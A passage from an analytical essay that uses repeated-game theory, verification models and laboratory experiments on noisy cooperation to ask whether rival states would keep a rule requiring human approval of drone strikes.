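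If A punished anyway, it would also run a risk. If false alarms occur in 5 per cent of months, there is a 95 per cent chance that B heard no alarm and expects restraint to continue. When B's alarm picks up A's punishment, B has good reason to treat it as an unprovoked breach.

The difficulty mostly disappears if both sides nearly always see the same thing. Mailath and Morris showed roughly that agreements built on public signals survive a small chance that the sides see different signals, provided each side strictly prefers to follow the agreement and considers only a limited number of past signals. A rule that punishes only recent breaches visible to everyone would come closest to meeting these conditions. But the best evidence of a hidden autonomous mode is visible only to its owner.

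### Ways around the problem

One solution is for each side to break the rule occasionally at random, so that its rival can no longer dismiss an alarm as noise. Sekiguchi, and later Bhaskar and Obara, constructed equilibria in which each player tracks what the other has probably seen. They assumed almost perfect monitoring, and Wolitzky describes constructions of this kind as delicate and difficult to generalise.

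*Belief-free* strategies, developed for the prisoner's dilemma by Piccione and by Ely and Välimäki, remove the need for such guesses. Each side complies in a generous mode and breaks the rule in a harsh mode. A generous side turns harsh with some small probability after an alarm, and a harsh side turns generous with another small probability after a quiet month. Each side sets these probabilities to make its rival earn exactly the same from complying as from breaking the rule, whichever mode the rival faces, so the rival has no reason to care what the other side saw.

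With *δ* at 0.95, *d* at 90 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, a generous side would turn harsh after about one alarm in 28, and a harsh side would turn generous again after about one quiet month in 14. Two sides that both start out generous would average 3.94 a month. However, this scheme needs much better evidence than one based on a public alarm. With the same false-alarm rate, *d* has to be at least 56 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for the public alarm. This is because a harsh side has to make it worthwhile for its rival to comply alone, at a payoff of 0. If the harsh side's evidence is weak, it has to return to the generous mode so readily that the harsh mode is no longer a punishment.

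It is also doubtful that anyone would behave this way. A government in such an equilibrium is exactly indifferent between complying and breaking the rule, yet it has to switch between them at just the right frequency. Wolitzky asks why a player with a slight, temporary preference for one option wouldn't simply follow it. A defence minister who slightly prefers keeping humans in charge this month would have no reason to carry out the punishment on which the deterrent depends.

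Another remedy is for each side to announce publicly what it saw, so that both can base their conduct on the announcements. Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) proved folk theorems on this basis. But each side needs an incentive to report honestly. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) points out that when actions are privately monitored, no precise evidence can show that a player lied. An army could invent an alarm as an excuse to switch on its own autonomous mode, or conceal a real one to preserve the agreement.

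Sugaya's scheme relies on long reviews. Suppose a player sees a good signal on 60 per cent of days when the other cooperates and on 30 per cent when the other defects. One day's signal is poor evidence, but over a year the player should see about 219 good signals if the other cooperates and about 110 if the other defects, and chance will almost never hide so large a difference. This assumes that the other player behaves the same way all year. A player who can infer from its own signals that its review is going very well, with perhaps 250 good days already certain, may use the surplus to cheat. Matsushima had avoided this problem by assuming independent signals. In Sugaya's scheme, players instead announce between reviews what they will do next, and a player who announces the wrong action suffers for it later. Besides patience and cheap talk, the result requires that every signal can occur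 whatever the players do, and that their signals can statistically distinguish each other's actions.

Other research bears on how much these schemes depend on talk. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, argue that theorists have paid too little attention to whether the equilibria behind folk theorems are robust. They identify conditions under which players who can talk need only *uniformly strict* equilibria, which avoid the exact indifference of belief-free strategies. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2021) presents a model in which cooperation is impossible without cheap talk. Reporting an alarm does not restrain anyone by itself, but in a repeated game, unlike a one-time prisoner's dilemma, it can let both sides know when punishment will start.

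Hörner and Olszewski removed the need for players to communicate by dividing the game into blocks. At the start of each block, a player can follow a generous or a harsh plan, and both are optimal whatever the other player has seen. Within the block, the players still coordinate on what has happened. Their 2006 result assumes almost perfect monitoring and their 2009 result almost public monitoring, so neither covers two armies with poor and separate evidence.

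Whether cooperation was possible with generally noisy private signals remained, in Kandori's words, "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". In *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2022) proved that it is possible in two-player games without cheap talk or a public randomising device. The proof turns each of Hörner and Olszewski's blocks into a long review, and the players exchange messages through their actions. Each player sees the other's actions only through noise, so the messages may be misread, and much of the proof deals with this.

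The theorem requires the players to be patient enough, and it holds only "generically", which excludes certain exceptional patterns of signals. Each player also needs enough different signals. The proof in the earlier working paper, Sugaya (2011), requires six when there are two players with two actions each. A simple alarm provides only two, sounding and silent. An army could get more by grading its evidence, for example by how fast a drone reacted and how many drones it saw at once, but these grades must vary with the enemy's conduct in a sufficiently rich way. Two hostile general staffs would also have to arrive at this mathematically constructed equilibrium without discussing it. The theorem shows that private evidence does not make compliance impossible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that rivals would find the required strategies.

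Finally, a player might buy better information. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, proved a folk theorem for players who can pay to observe each other's current actions accurately, however high the price. This assumption removes the main difficulty with a human-control rule, which is that a rival may be unable to find out at any price who approved an attack.

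### How much patience makes up for poor evidence

Folk theorems usually hold the quality of the signals fixed and let patience grow without limit. Governments need to know what happens when both are limited. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium, whether signals are public or private,

gain from deviating ≤ √[*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

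All three quantities are averages over the whole game. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the pattern of signals. For a simple alarm and a player that is meant to comply, it equals (*d* − *f*)²/(*f*(1 − *f*)). With *d* at 30 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, detectability is about 1.3. If *f* rises to 20 per cent, detectability falls to about 0.06, even though the alarm still catches 30 per cent of breaches.

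Under the formula, halving the gap between *d* and *f* while *f* stays the same cuts detectability to a quarter, so *δ*/(1 − *δ*) has to be four times as large to compensate. A government with a *δ* of 0.95 would then need one of about 0.987, which means caring about roughly the next six years instead of the next twenty months. The variance term reflects the harm done by false alarms. If payoffs never vary, because nobody is ever punished, only near-perfect evidence can deter a breach.

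Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which each signal is right with the same probability, whatever the player did. With *δ* at 0.95, signals that are right 60 per cent of the time allow joint cooperation in at most 87 per cent of periods, with earlier periods counting for more. At 55 per cent accuracy the limit is 48 per cent, and below about 53.6 per cent accuracy it is zero. Real players may well fall short of these limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that cooperation is possible if detectability is large enough compared with impatience, but this partial converse covers only public signals.

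The bound holds even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and privately advises each side. Altmann's trusted intermediary, who would vouch for records of attacks, could overcome some of the problems of private monitoring by sharing existing evidence sensibly, but this could not raise the bound. The records could raise it, because they would be new evidence.

Treaties with many members need even more evidence. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2021), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when players have too little information for their number and patience, they act almost as if each period were the last. With enough information, they can sustain cooperation through random audits in which each player is equally likely to be checked in every period. A hundred governments cannot rely on a single indicator of whether "somebody" is cheating, because one government's cheating would barely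 affect it.

### Why a good name wears out

A government might keep a human-control rule to protect its reputation. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines how long this motive can last. In its main model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and see only a noisy signal of the player's conduct. The opponents think the player may be a "commitment type", which always keeps its promise, rather than a normal player, which maximizes its own payoff. In the paper's example, a normal player gets a payoff of 2 for keeping its promise to an opponent who trusts it and 3 for cheating one, but only 1 once nobody trusts it.

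Opponents' uncertainty about the normal player's type helps that player at first. Fudenberg and Levine showed that if the player is patient enough, the average payoff it expects at the start will be close to 2 or higher. Cripps and colleagues proved that this advantage cannot last, because opponents eventually learn which type they face.

This happens because a single piece of evidence barely changes a settled opinion. Suppose a rival is 99 per cent sure that a government is principled, and an alarm is twice as likely if the government is not. One alarm lowers the rival's confidence only to 98 per cent. If the rival had begun at 50 per cent, the same alarm would have lowered it to 33 per cent. A government with an excellent reputation can therefore cheat once with little damage to that reputation, and it has the same temptation next month. The small breaches add up to a pattern that reveals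 the government is not principled. With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last because a single breach would reveal the truth and bring on the punishment.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, studies private reputations, where a player cannot tell what others think of it. This is closer to the position of a government whose rival keeps its evidence secret.

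A reputation can last, however, if it is for conduct that would be an equilibrium of the one-time game anyway. In an assurance game, for example, a government known for complying has no reason to cheat a rival that trusts it. Reputation is therefore least durable in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would be most useful. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations matter in the long run only if uncertainty about a player's type is renewed, for example because the type can change. A new government or high command could renew that uncertainty, since rivals would no longer be sure whom they were dealing with and its early conduct would again influence their beliefs. But a change of leadership can also replace a principled government with an opportunistic one.

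### Whether war is a repeated game

A hidden autonomous mode is useful mainly in war. In peacetime there is nothing to attack, so *g* may be close to zero, and even a government that intends to cheat can comply for decades without giving anything up. Its peacetime record would be weak evidence of what it will do when a breach could save an air force. War also lowers *δ* if the government expects the fighting to end soon or doubts that it will survive a defeat.

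The table applies the condition for permanent punishment after a public alarm, with *f* = 5 per cent and *c* − *p* = 2. If *δ* reflects only the chance that the war continues, its three values correspond to expected war lengths of 20, 5 and 2 months.

| *δ* | Detection needed if *g* = 1 | Detection needed if *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 30.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | impossible |

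If both sides know when the war will end, the threat of punishment fails. In the last month nobody can punish a breach, so both sides break the rule. Since they will do this regardless of what happened the month before, nothing deters a breach in that earlier month either, and the same reasoning applies to every month back to the first. An uncertain end date avoids this, although a side that is sure it is about to lose may treat the present month as its last.

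The calculations also assume that the alarm sounds in the month of the breach. Investigators may need much longer to work out whether an operator approved a strike. Suppose there are no false alarms, *δ* is 0.8 and *g* is 1. With prompt alarms, a detection rate of 12.5 per cent is enough to deter a breach. If the evidence takes six months to arrive, the rate must be at least 48 per cent. If it takes a year, even certain detection is not enough, because the discounted future losses are only about half of the immediate gain.

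A war also does not start afresh every month, as a standard repeated game does. An attack that destroys half the enemy's drones changes what both sides can do afterwards, including how severely the victim can punish. Game theorists model this with *stochastic games*, in which the situation carries over from one period to the next. A successful surprise can lower *c* − *p* for the attacker, because its weakened rival is now less dangerous without restraint. *L* then shrinks exactly when *g* is largest. *L* is also smaller if the rival never had an autonomous mode to switch on in reply.

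The theory fits a long conflict with frequent small strikes much better than an invasion expected to end in a week. In the long conflict, each breach gains little, both sides expect to be fighting next year, and a pattern can emerge from hundreds of attacks. Competing banks that promise human review of loan refusals are in a similar position, because they make thousands of decisions a month and have decades of business ahead. A state planning the short invasion has almost none of these reasons to keep the rule.

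## Planning for a hidden cheater: inspection costs, hedging and costly signals

A defence planner may assume the worst about a rival, without estimating how likely it is to cheat, and choose whatever does best in that case. Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*. In the payoff table for one-time choices, the worst result of complying is 0 and the worst result of defecting is 2, so the planner defects. The planner does so in the assurance game as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, because maximin ignores the 4 that mutual compliance would bring. Two governments that prefer joint compliance to any other outcome will then both break the human-control rule, and each will see the other cheat as it had assumed.

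In the assurance game, a planner who weighs probabilities complies once it thinks the rival is at least 2/3 likely to comply. At 90 per cent, complying yields 3.6 on average and defecting yields 2.9. A worst-case planner still defects, giving up an average of 0.7 to rule out a payoff of 0.

Accepting that loss can be reasonable for a government that has no real evidence about its rival and could not recover from a mistake. The severity of a disaster does not by itself justify worst-case planning, since a planner can give the disaster a very low payoff and still weigh probabilities. A better argument is that the probability may itself be a guess, though a planner can allow for that without assuming the worst outright. Suppose the planner puts the chance of compliance at 95 per cent, but gives a weight *w* to the possibility that the estimate is worthless and the rival is cheating. The planner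 should then comply as long as 0.95 × (1 − *w*) is at least 2/3, which allows *w* to be just under 30 per cent.

The rule's recommendation also depends on which disaster the planner has in mind. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Washington and Beijing came close to fighting in the spring of 2026 because of an intelligence report that an AI had written and that was false. A planner whose worst case is a war started by the country's own software would keep humans in charge, while a colleague who applies the same reasoning to a different worst case would remove them.

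Some sceptics of arms control presume cheating because of what they believe about rivals. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, derides the idea that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. If so, the loss *L* that follows an alarm is small and cheating is more attractive. Unlike maximin, these are claims about the world that evidence could in principle refute.

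A presumption of cheating is hard to refute when the suspect is good at hiding. If a planner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and investigators would miss a cheater nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 78 per cent. American intelligence agencies reasoned much like this in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption and attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment.

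### A hedge looks like a breach

A government that wants to comply but fears a cheating rival can *hedge*, or keep the forbidden option ready, by installing the autonomous mode but leaving it off. If the rival turns out to be cheating, the government can switch the mode on and lose less. Like better defences, a hedge therefore reduces how much the government must trust its rival before it is willing to comply.

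Suppose the rival is 80 per cent confident that the government is honest, and then learns from a captured drone that the mode exists. Every cheater has the mode. If half of all honest governments would also install it as a hedge, the rival's confidence falls to 67 per cent, which is just enough for it to keep complying. If only a quarter would, its confidence falls to 50 per cent and it defects.

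A hedge is therefore least alarming where every government hedges, but inspectors there can't tell honest governments from cheaters by searching for autonomous modes. A hedge also gives the rival a new reason to worry, whatever it believes about the other government's intentions, because a government that has already installed and tested the mode can break the rule in minutes, with no development programme for spies to notice. The rival may respond by installing a hedge too, as is usual in a security dilemma.

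A government could reduce the effect by storing the hardware needed for switching over separately from the aircraft, for instance in a module that crews would need days to fit. It would give up some protection in return for a delay that the rival might be able to see. This works only if the module is hard to duplicate. Sealing software in a vault would prove little, because the government could have kept a copy.

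### What else the inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why rivals so rarely limit their arms, because a state can always let the other side inspect its arms. They ask why states don't allow enough inspection.

In their model, state A watches state B, which might arm. In each period, A either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. B can then pay a cost *k* to try to arm in secret, which succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *d*, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors, and there are no false alarms.

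A can reward B for restraint only out of *S*, the amount that both save by avoiding conflict and arming. B will not cheat behind the inspectors' backs if

*δ*[*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*,

where *W* is what B gets from a conflict once it is armed and *V* is what it gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose, either because A detects the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and A finds out that B is armed. The right side is B's expected gain from trying. The faster B can arm and the more it would gain, the higher *d* must be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

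Inspectors may also learn where B keeps its other weapons, how it guards them and what is wrong with them. This improves A's prospects in a conflict, and if they improve enough, A will prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The *security requirement* is that inspection must not reveal enough to make A prefer attacking. In the model, the sum of what A could get by attacking and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly must not exceed the total value of what is in dispute.

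The table applies both conditions to an invented case with a *δ* of 0.95. The dispute is worth 20. A conflict today would give A 10 and B 6, but B would get 14 once armed. An attempt to arm costs 0.5 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Without inspectors, *d* is 20 per cent. For each additional ten percentage points of detection, B's payoff from a conflict falls by the amount in the left-hand column and A's rises by the same amount.

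| Shift from B to A per ten points | Lowest *d* that deters B | Highest *d* that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 53% |

In the last row, no level of inspection suits both sides. As inspectors learn more, the safe limit falls, and the level needed to deter B rises because a state that expects to do badly in a conflict gains more by arming first. In the top row, where inspectors learn only whether B complies, a deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because perfect inspection would leave a cheater no better off than with no deal. They also show, in an online appendix, that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

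Weapon software fits the model imperfectly, and the differences mostly make a deal harder. The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain, but Altmann objected that an owner can load different software after the inspectors leave. The model also assumes that B's success becomes known at once, because B wants to bargain with its new strength. But a hidden autonomous mode may be most useful as a surprise, so its owner could keep collecting the reward for compliance after breaking the deal.

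Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq, where inspectors could not be sure of disarmament without entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Most of the inspections Iraq obstructed were of these sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that intrusive enough inspections would have satisfied Washington, and point to the Iraq Survey Group, which did establish the truth about Iraq's weapons. But that group worked after the 2003 invasion, when there was no longer a regime to protect.

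Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy by measuring one fact and hiding the rest. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that used neutron signatures to tell apart two missiles that looked identical from the outside. They find no comparable physical measurement for AI systems.

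Researchers are trying to build one for large computing centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, power sensors and interviews with staff. Confidential analysis would protect the models, data and code, which in Coe and Vaynman's terms would lower the shift in the left-hand column. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, six independent layers would together catch 88 per cent of violations. But if each layer also gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods without a violation, there would be at least one false alarm in 26 per cent of those periods, so inspectors would need a rule for acting on a single alarm.

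Baker and colleagues say that it will probably be possible to bypass the technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical access can often replace immature technology, but this brings back the exposure that the technology was meant to avoid. Baker and colleagues' scheme also covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not cover the far smaller computer that releases a drone's missile.

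### Placing weapon software on two scales

This trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), rate weapons technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, based on physical form, development, deployment and how quickly one use can be converted to the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors must see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more of what the owner wants to hide when integration is high.

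Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and also widespread. They coded 24 technologies in 29 episodes and placed five in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no verification. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but they are few and isolated, so states have accepted intrusive inspections.

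The software that lets a drone attack without approval seems to fall deep in the dead zone. It is hard to distinguish for the same reasons that a breach is hard to see. It also looks highly integrated, because armed forces can use the same image recognition for surveillance, navigation and missile guidance. An inspector who learned what the software recognises might also learn how to hide a tank from it.

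Two features of the study weaken this placement. Vaynman and Volpe separate military from civilian uses, whereas a human-control rule separates two military uses of the same weapon. If the scale is redrawn to fit, the software ranks even lower, because a civilian drone can at least be distinguished by its lack of a missile. Their data also leave out components and enabling technologies, and therefore targeting software. Most of these excluded technologies would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreement, which would have appeared to support the theory, although states may have had little to gain from limiting them anyway. The study therefore offers an argument about weapon software but does not test it directly. Even within the data, the lack of a treaty on motor vehicles is weak evidence for the theory, since few governments would want to give up trucks.

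The rating for integration is the less certain of the two. Integration is high if inspectors must read all the targeting software. If they need to read only the part that releases the weapon, as Mittelsteadt proposed, they would see much less of what armies want to hide. The problem would then resemble the nuclear one, provided that the owner could not change the software afterwards, because inspectors would examine something narrow intrusively.

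Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail and suggest that states limit behaviour instead, because others can observe the effects of actions. A human-control rule already limits behaviour, but the behaviour it limits has no distinctive effects. Their advice would support limiting something an enemy can see, such as where drones may attack or how many may attack at once.

### Acting before there is proof

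*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a model in which peace prevails when rivals can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large shift in power. If an investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with the result. Knowing this, the rival may strike without conclusive evidence. For example, if a strike means a loss of 10 but would prevent a loss of 40, it is worthwhile once the chance of a hidden programme exceeds 25 per cent. The rival will then sometimes attack a state that has kept its promise not to arm.

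Coe and Vaynman add that hidden arming leads to war only if the watching side cannot commit to not exploiting what inspectors would find. Otherwise the suspected state could let inspectors in.

A preventive war over an autonomous mode is much less likely than one over a nuclear programme. Bombing an enrichment plant may delay a nuclear weapon by years, but a strike would do little to stop an autonomous mode because engineers can restore the software from a copy. It is easier for a state that suspects cheating to switch on its own autonomous mode. War and counter-arming are equivalent responses in Coe and Vaynman's model, but here most of the damage to the human-control rule would come from counter-arming. During a war, when each side is already bombing the other's drone factories, a state that suspects cheating may also give those factories higher priority as targets.

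Fujimoto and Benz describe a related proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The threat can deter only projects that rivals are likely to notice in time, and a huge computing centre is easier to notice than a change to a drone's software.

A state with a secret capability could also reveal it, a choice that Brendan Green and Austin Long studied in 2020. Revealing a capability can impress a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare a counter, so a state has more reason to reveal one that it can replace or that the rival would struggle to counter. An autonomous mode that keeps drones fighting under jamming might be worth revealing, since jamming is the obvious counter and the mode defeats it. But if the rule forbids possession, revealing the mode means admitting a breach, so states would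 be freer to reveal it under a rule that forbids only its use.

### Signals that a cheater would not send

An honest government that wants to prove its honesty can try to send a *costly signal*, an act that a party intending to defect would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A state *sinks costs* when it takes a loss at once, whatever it does later, for instance by moving troops to a border. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public pledge that voters would punish her for abandoning.

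A government cannot show that it is honest merely by spending money, because a cheater would be willing to spend more. If a government with the assurance game's payoffs gains its rival's trust, its payoff rises from 2 to 4, so it would spend up to 2 for that trust. A government with the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs would use the trust to defect alone and get 5 instead of 2, so it would spend up to 3. A convincing act must lower a cheater's payoff by more than 3 and an honest government's by less than 2, so it has to interfere with full autonomy itself.

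Tying hands changes the incentive to cheat only if breaches become public. The penalty must be at least 10 to cancel a gain of 1 if one breach in ten becomes public, and at least 50 if one in fifty does.

Andrew Kydd's account of *reassurance* shows how rivals can build trust in steps. One side makes a concession large enough that an untrustworthy state would not copy it, but small enough that an honest state can bear the risk. Suppose the two sides play for four-fifths of the stakes now and one-fifth later, and comply later only if both complied at first. Against an honest rival, a cheater who complies first and cheats later gets 4 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2, or 4.2. Cheating immediately gets it 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2, or 4.4, so it cheats at the first step and reveals itself. An honest government now needs to be only 57 per cent confident that its rival is honest, instead of 67, because it can no longer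 lose everything to a betrayal at the first step. If the first step were half of the stakes, the cheater would do better to comply and wait. The scheme also requires both sides to see what happened at the first step, so the concession can't be another promise about who approves attacks.

The most direct visible concession would be a drone that cannot release a weapon without a live signal from an operator, perhaps because it has no on-board computer able to recognise targets. A state planning full autonomy would have to give it up in that fleet. This could sway even a worst-case planner, who ignores evidence of good intentions but has to take account of what the rival's weapons can physically do. But an enemy would also learn from the demonstration that jamming will disarm the drones, which is another example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The owner could also fit a better computer later,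 or keep a second fleet elsewhere.

A domestic law that sends officers to prison for authorising unapproved attacks would constrain a government where courts are independent and journalists can investigate. It would place almost no constraint on a cheating government that controls the courts and the press, and secret exemptions could make it just as ineffective in any country. The law still makes it harder to abandon the rule openly without warning, since a rival would probably notice its repeal.

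Forgone purchases are visible in budgets, but they are weak evidence of compliance when the forbidden capability is software that the air force can install on drones it already owns. Spending on people may be more informative. A government that intends to have a person approve every attack needs thousands of trained operators and ground stations, so it would pay for them anyway. A government planning full autonomy would have no use for much of this spending, but might still pay to hide a breach, because a large corps of operators would remove one of the few outward signs, which is having more drones in a swarm than the available operators could control.

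## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with noisy information

The folk theorems do not predict whether rivals with noisy evidence will keep a human-control rule or break it, because both can be equilibria. Economists have studied this by paying volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players' actions are sometimes disguised by random noise.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated game with anonymous partners on computers. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average, and then everyone got a new partner. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. Defecting changed neither player's score. In the main versions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Both players saw the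 resulting move, but only the player who had made it learnt whether the computer had changed it. A partner's defection could therefore be deliberate or accidental, as could an attack that a government blames on a software fault.

The table gives results from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. A *lenient* strategy does not punish a first defection.

| Partner's gain when a player cooperates | Chance of reversal | Cooperation, all rounds | Players with lenient strategies |
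|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% |
| 8 | none | 78% | 40% |

The theory predicts more cooperation in the second version than in the first, and cooperation rose from 32 to 49 per cent of rounds. Allowing for reversals, a player gained 1.5 points on average by defecting. Under the condition for permanent punishment after a public alarm, the threat of punishment can deter a gain of up to 1.3 points in the first version and 2.6 in the second. Constant defection was the only equilibrium in the first version, though people still cooperated in almost a third of rounds.

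### Slow to punish

Fudenberg and colleagues compared players' moves with 20 candidate strategies to find out which ones people used. The grim trigger, which punishes permanently after a single defection, accounted for only 4 to 11 per cent of players in the three noisy versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Many more players waited longer before punishing. Some played *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Others punished permanently, but only after two or three bad rounds in succession, and they made up 46 per cent of players in the version where the partner gained 4 points. In the version where the partner gained 8, a majority used strategies that return to cooperation. However, games of about eight rounds are too short to distinguish a permanent punishment from a long one, so some players who seemed unforgiving may have been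 willing to relent later.

Waiting for a second defection before retaliating earned more points when cooperation was valuable. In the 8-point version, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 24.0 for the grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. When two grim players meet, there is a 23 per cent chance in every round that the computer reverses at least one of their moves, so their cooperation lasts only about four rounds. In the 3-point version the order was reversed, with 3.7 points for constant defection, 3.0 for the grim trigger and 1.5 for tit-for-two-tats. It is therefore not always wise for a government to overlook a first alarm.

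Lenient strategies can also be exploited. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers tit-for-two-tats except by accident, so tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium when everyone plays it. Hardly anyone in the experiment exploited this, perhaps because there was so little to gain. In the 8-point version, the best exploitative strategy tested would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative one. A defence ministry with a planning staff and more to gain might search harder for ways to exploit leniency.

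In the same version, 16 per cent of people defected in more than 85 per cent of rounds, although this was a poor strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players never discovered their mistake because they almost never tried cooperating. Similarly, a planner who assumes the worst about a rival never sees how the rival would respond to restraint. Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

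### When each player sees a different signal

At Harvard, both players saw the same moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) also tested private signals, which are closer to the situation of two armies. The experiment recruited 206 people at New York University, and after each round the game had a 0.9 probability of continuing. On average, each player got 42.2 points if both cooperated and 19.8 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50.2 and the other got 11.8.

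One group saw their partners' moves exactly. The other two groups saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In one of these groups the signals were public, so each player saw the signals about both players' moves, while in the other they were private and each player saw only the signal about the partner's move. The researchers added the same random variation to everyone's payoffs, so the groups differed only in their information. The first two cooperation rates in the table are for the last four games.

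| | Exact view | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| Cooperation, first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Players who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Players using the grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |

Players cooperated no less when they received private signals than when they saw their partner's actions exactly. In theory, a player who is certain that the partner cooperated should dismiss a bad signal as an error, but nobody in the laboratory could be certain. With private signals, 39 per cent of players defected in the first round, so a bad signal after that round was right about 85 per cent of the time, and players had reason to believe it. Rivals who had both kept a rule for years would find it harder to believe a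 bad signal.

The most popular cooperative strategy with private signals, used by about 20 per cent of players, was to keep a running tally of good and bad signals and cooperate unless the bad ones outnumbered the good ones. This strategy resembles a crude version of the long reviews in Sugaya's proofs. Another 10 per cent of players punished permanently after three bad signals in a row.

Players showed little sign of using the belief-free strategies that theorists devised for private monitoring. In the simplest version, players should react more strongly to noisy signals than to exact ones. Their cooperation rate should be 37 percentage points higher after a good private signal than after a bad one, but only 29 points higher after a good move than after a bad one when they see moves exactly. Aoyagi and colleagues measured gaps of 30 points with private signals and 35 points with exact observation,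 so people reacted more strongly to the better evidence. They note that an earlier experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, which varied the accuracy of private signals, also found stronger reactions to more accurate ones.

In the published version of the experiment, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that people change their strategies in ways that reduce the effect of noise. But in a 2009 experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation still fell steadily as a public signal became noisier. In the same year, Duffy and Ochs reshuffled partners within a group after every round, so that nobody saw what happened in other pairs. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough to sustain it in theory. This suggests that cooperation may be hard to sustain in treaties with many members who watch only their immediate rivals.

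Knowing the other side's intentions seems to help cooperation a great deal. Aoyagi and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber in which players could see what their partners had meant to do, and mostly ignored accidents. A government whose drone attacks by mistake could benefit from evidence that nobody ordered the attack, but only if the rival could trust that evidence.

### Promises for money

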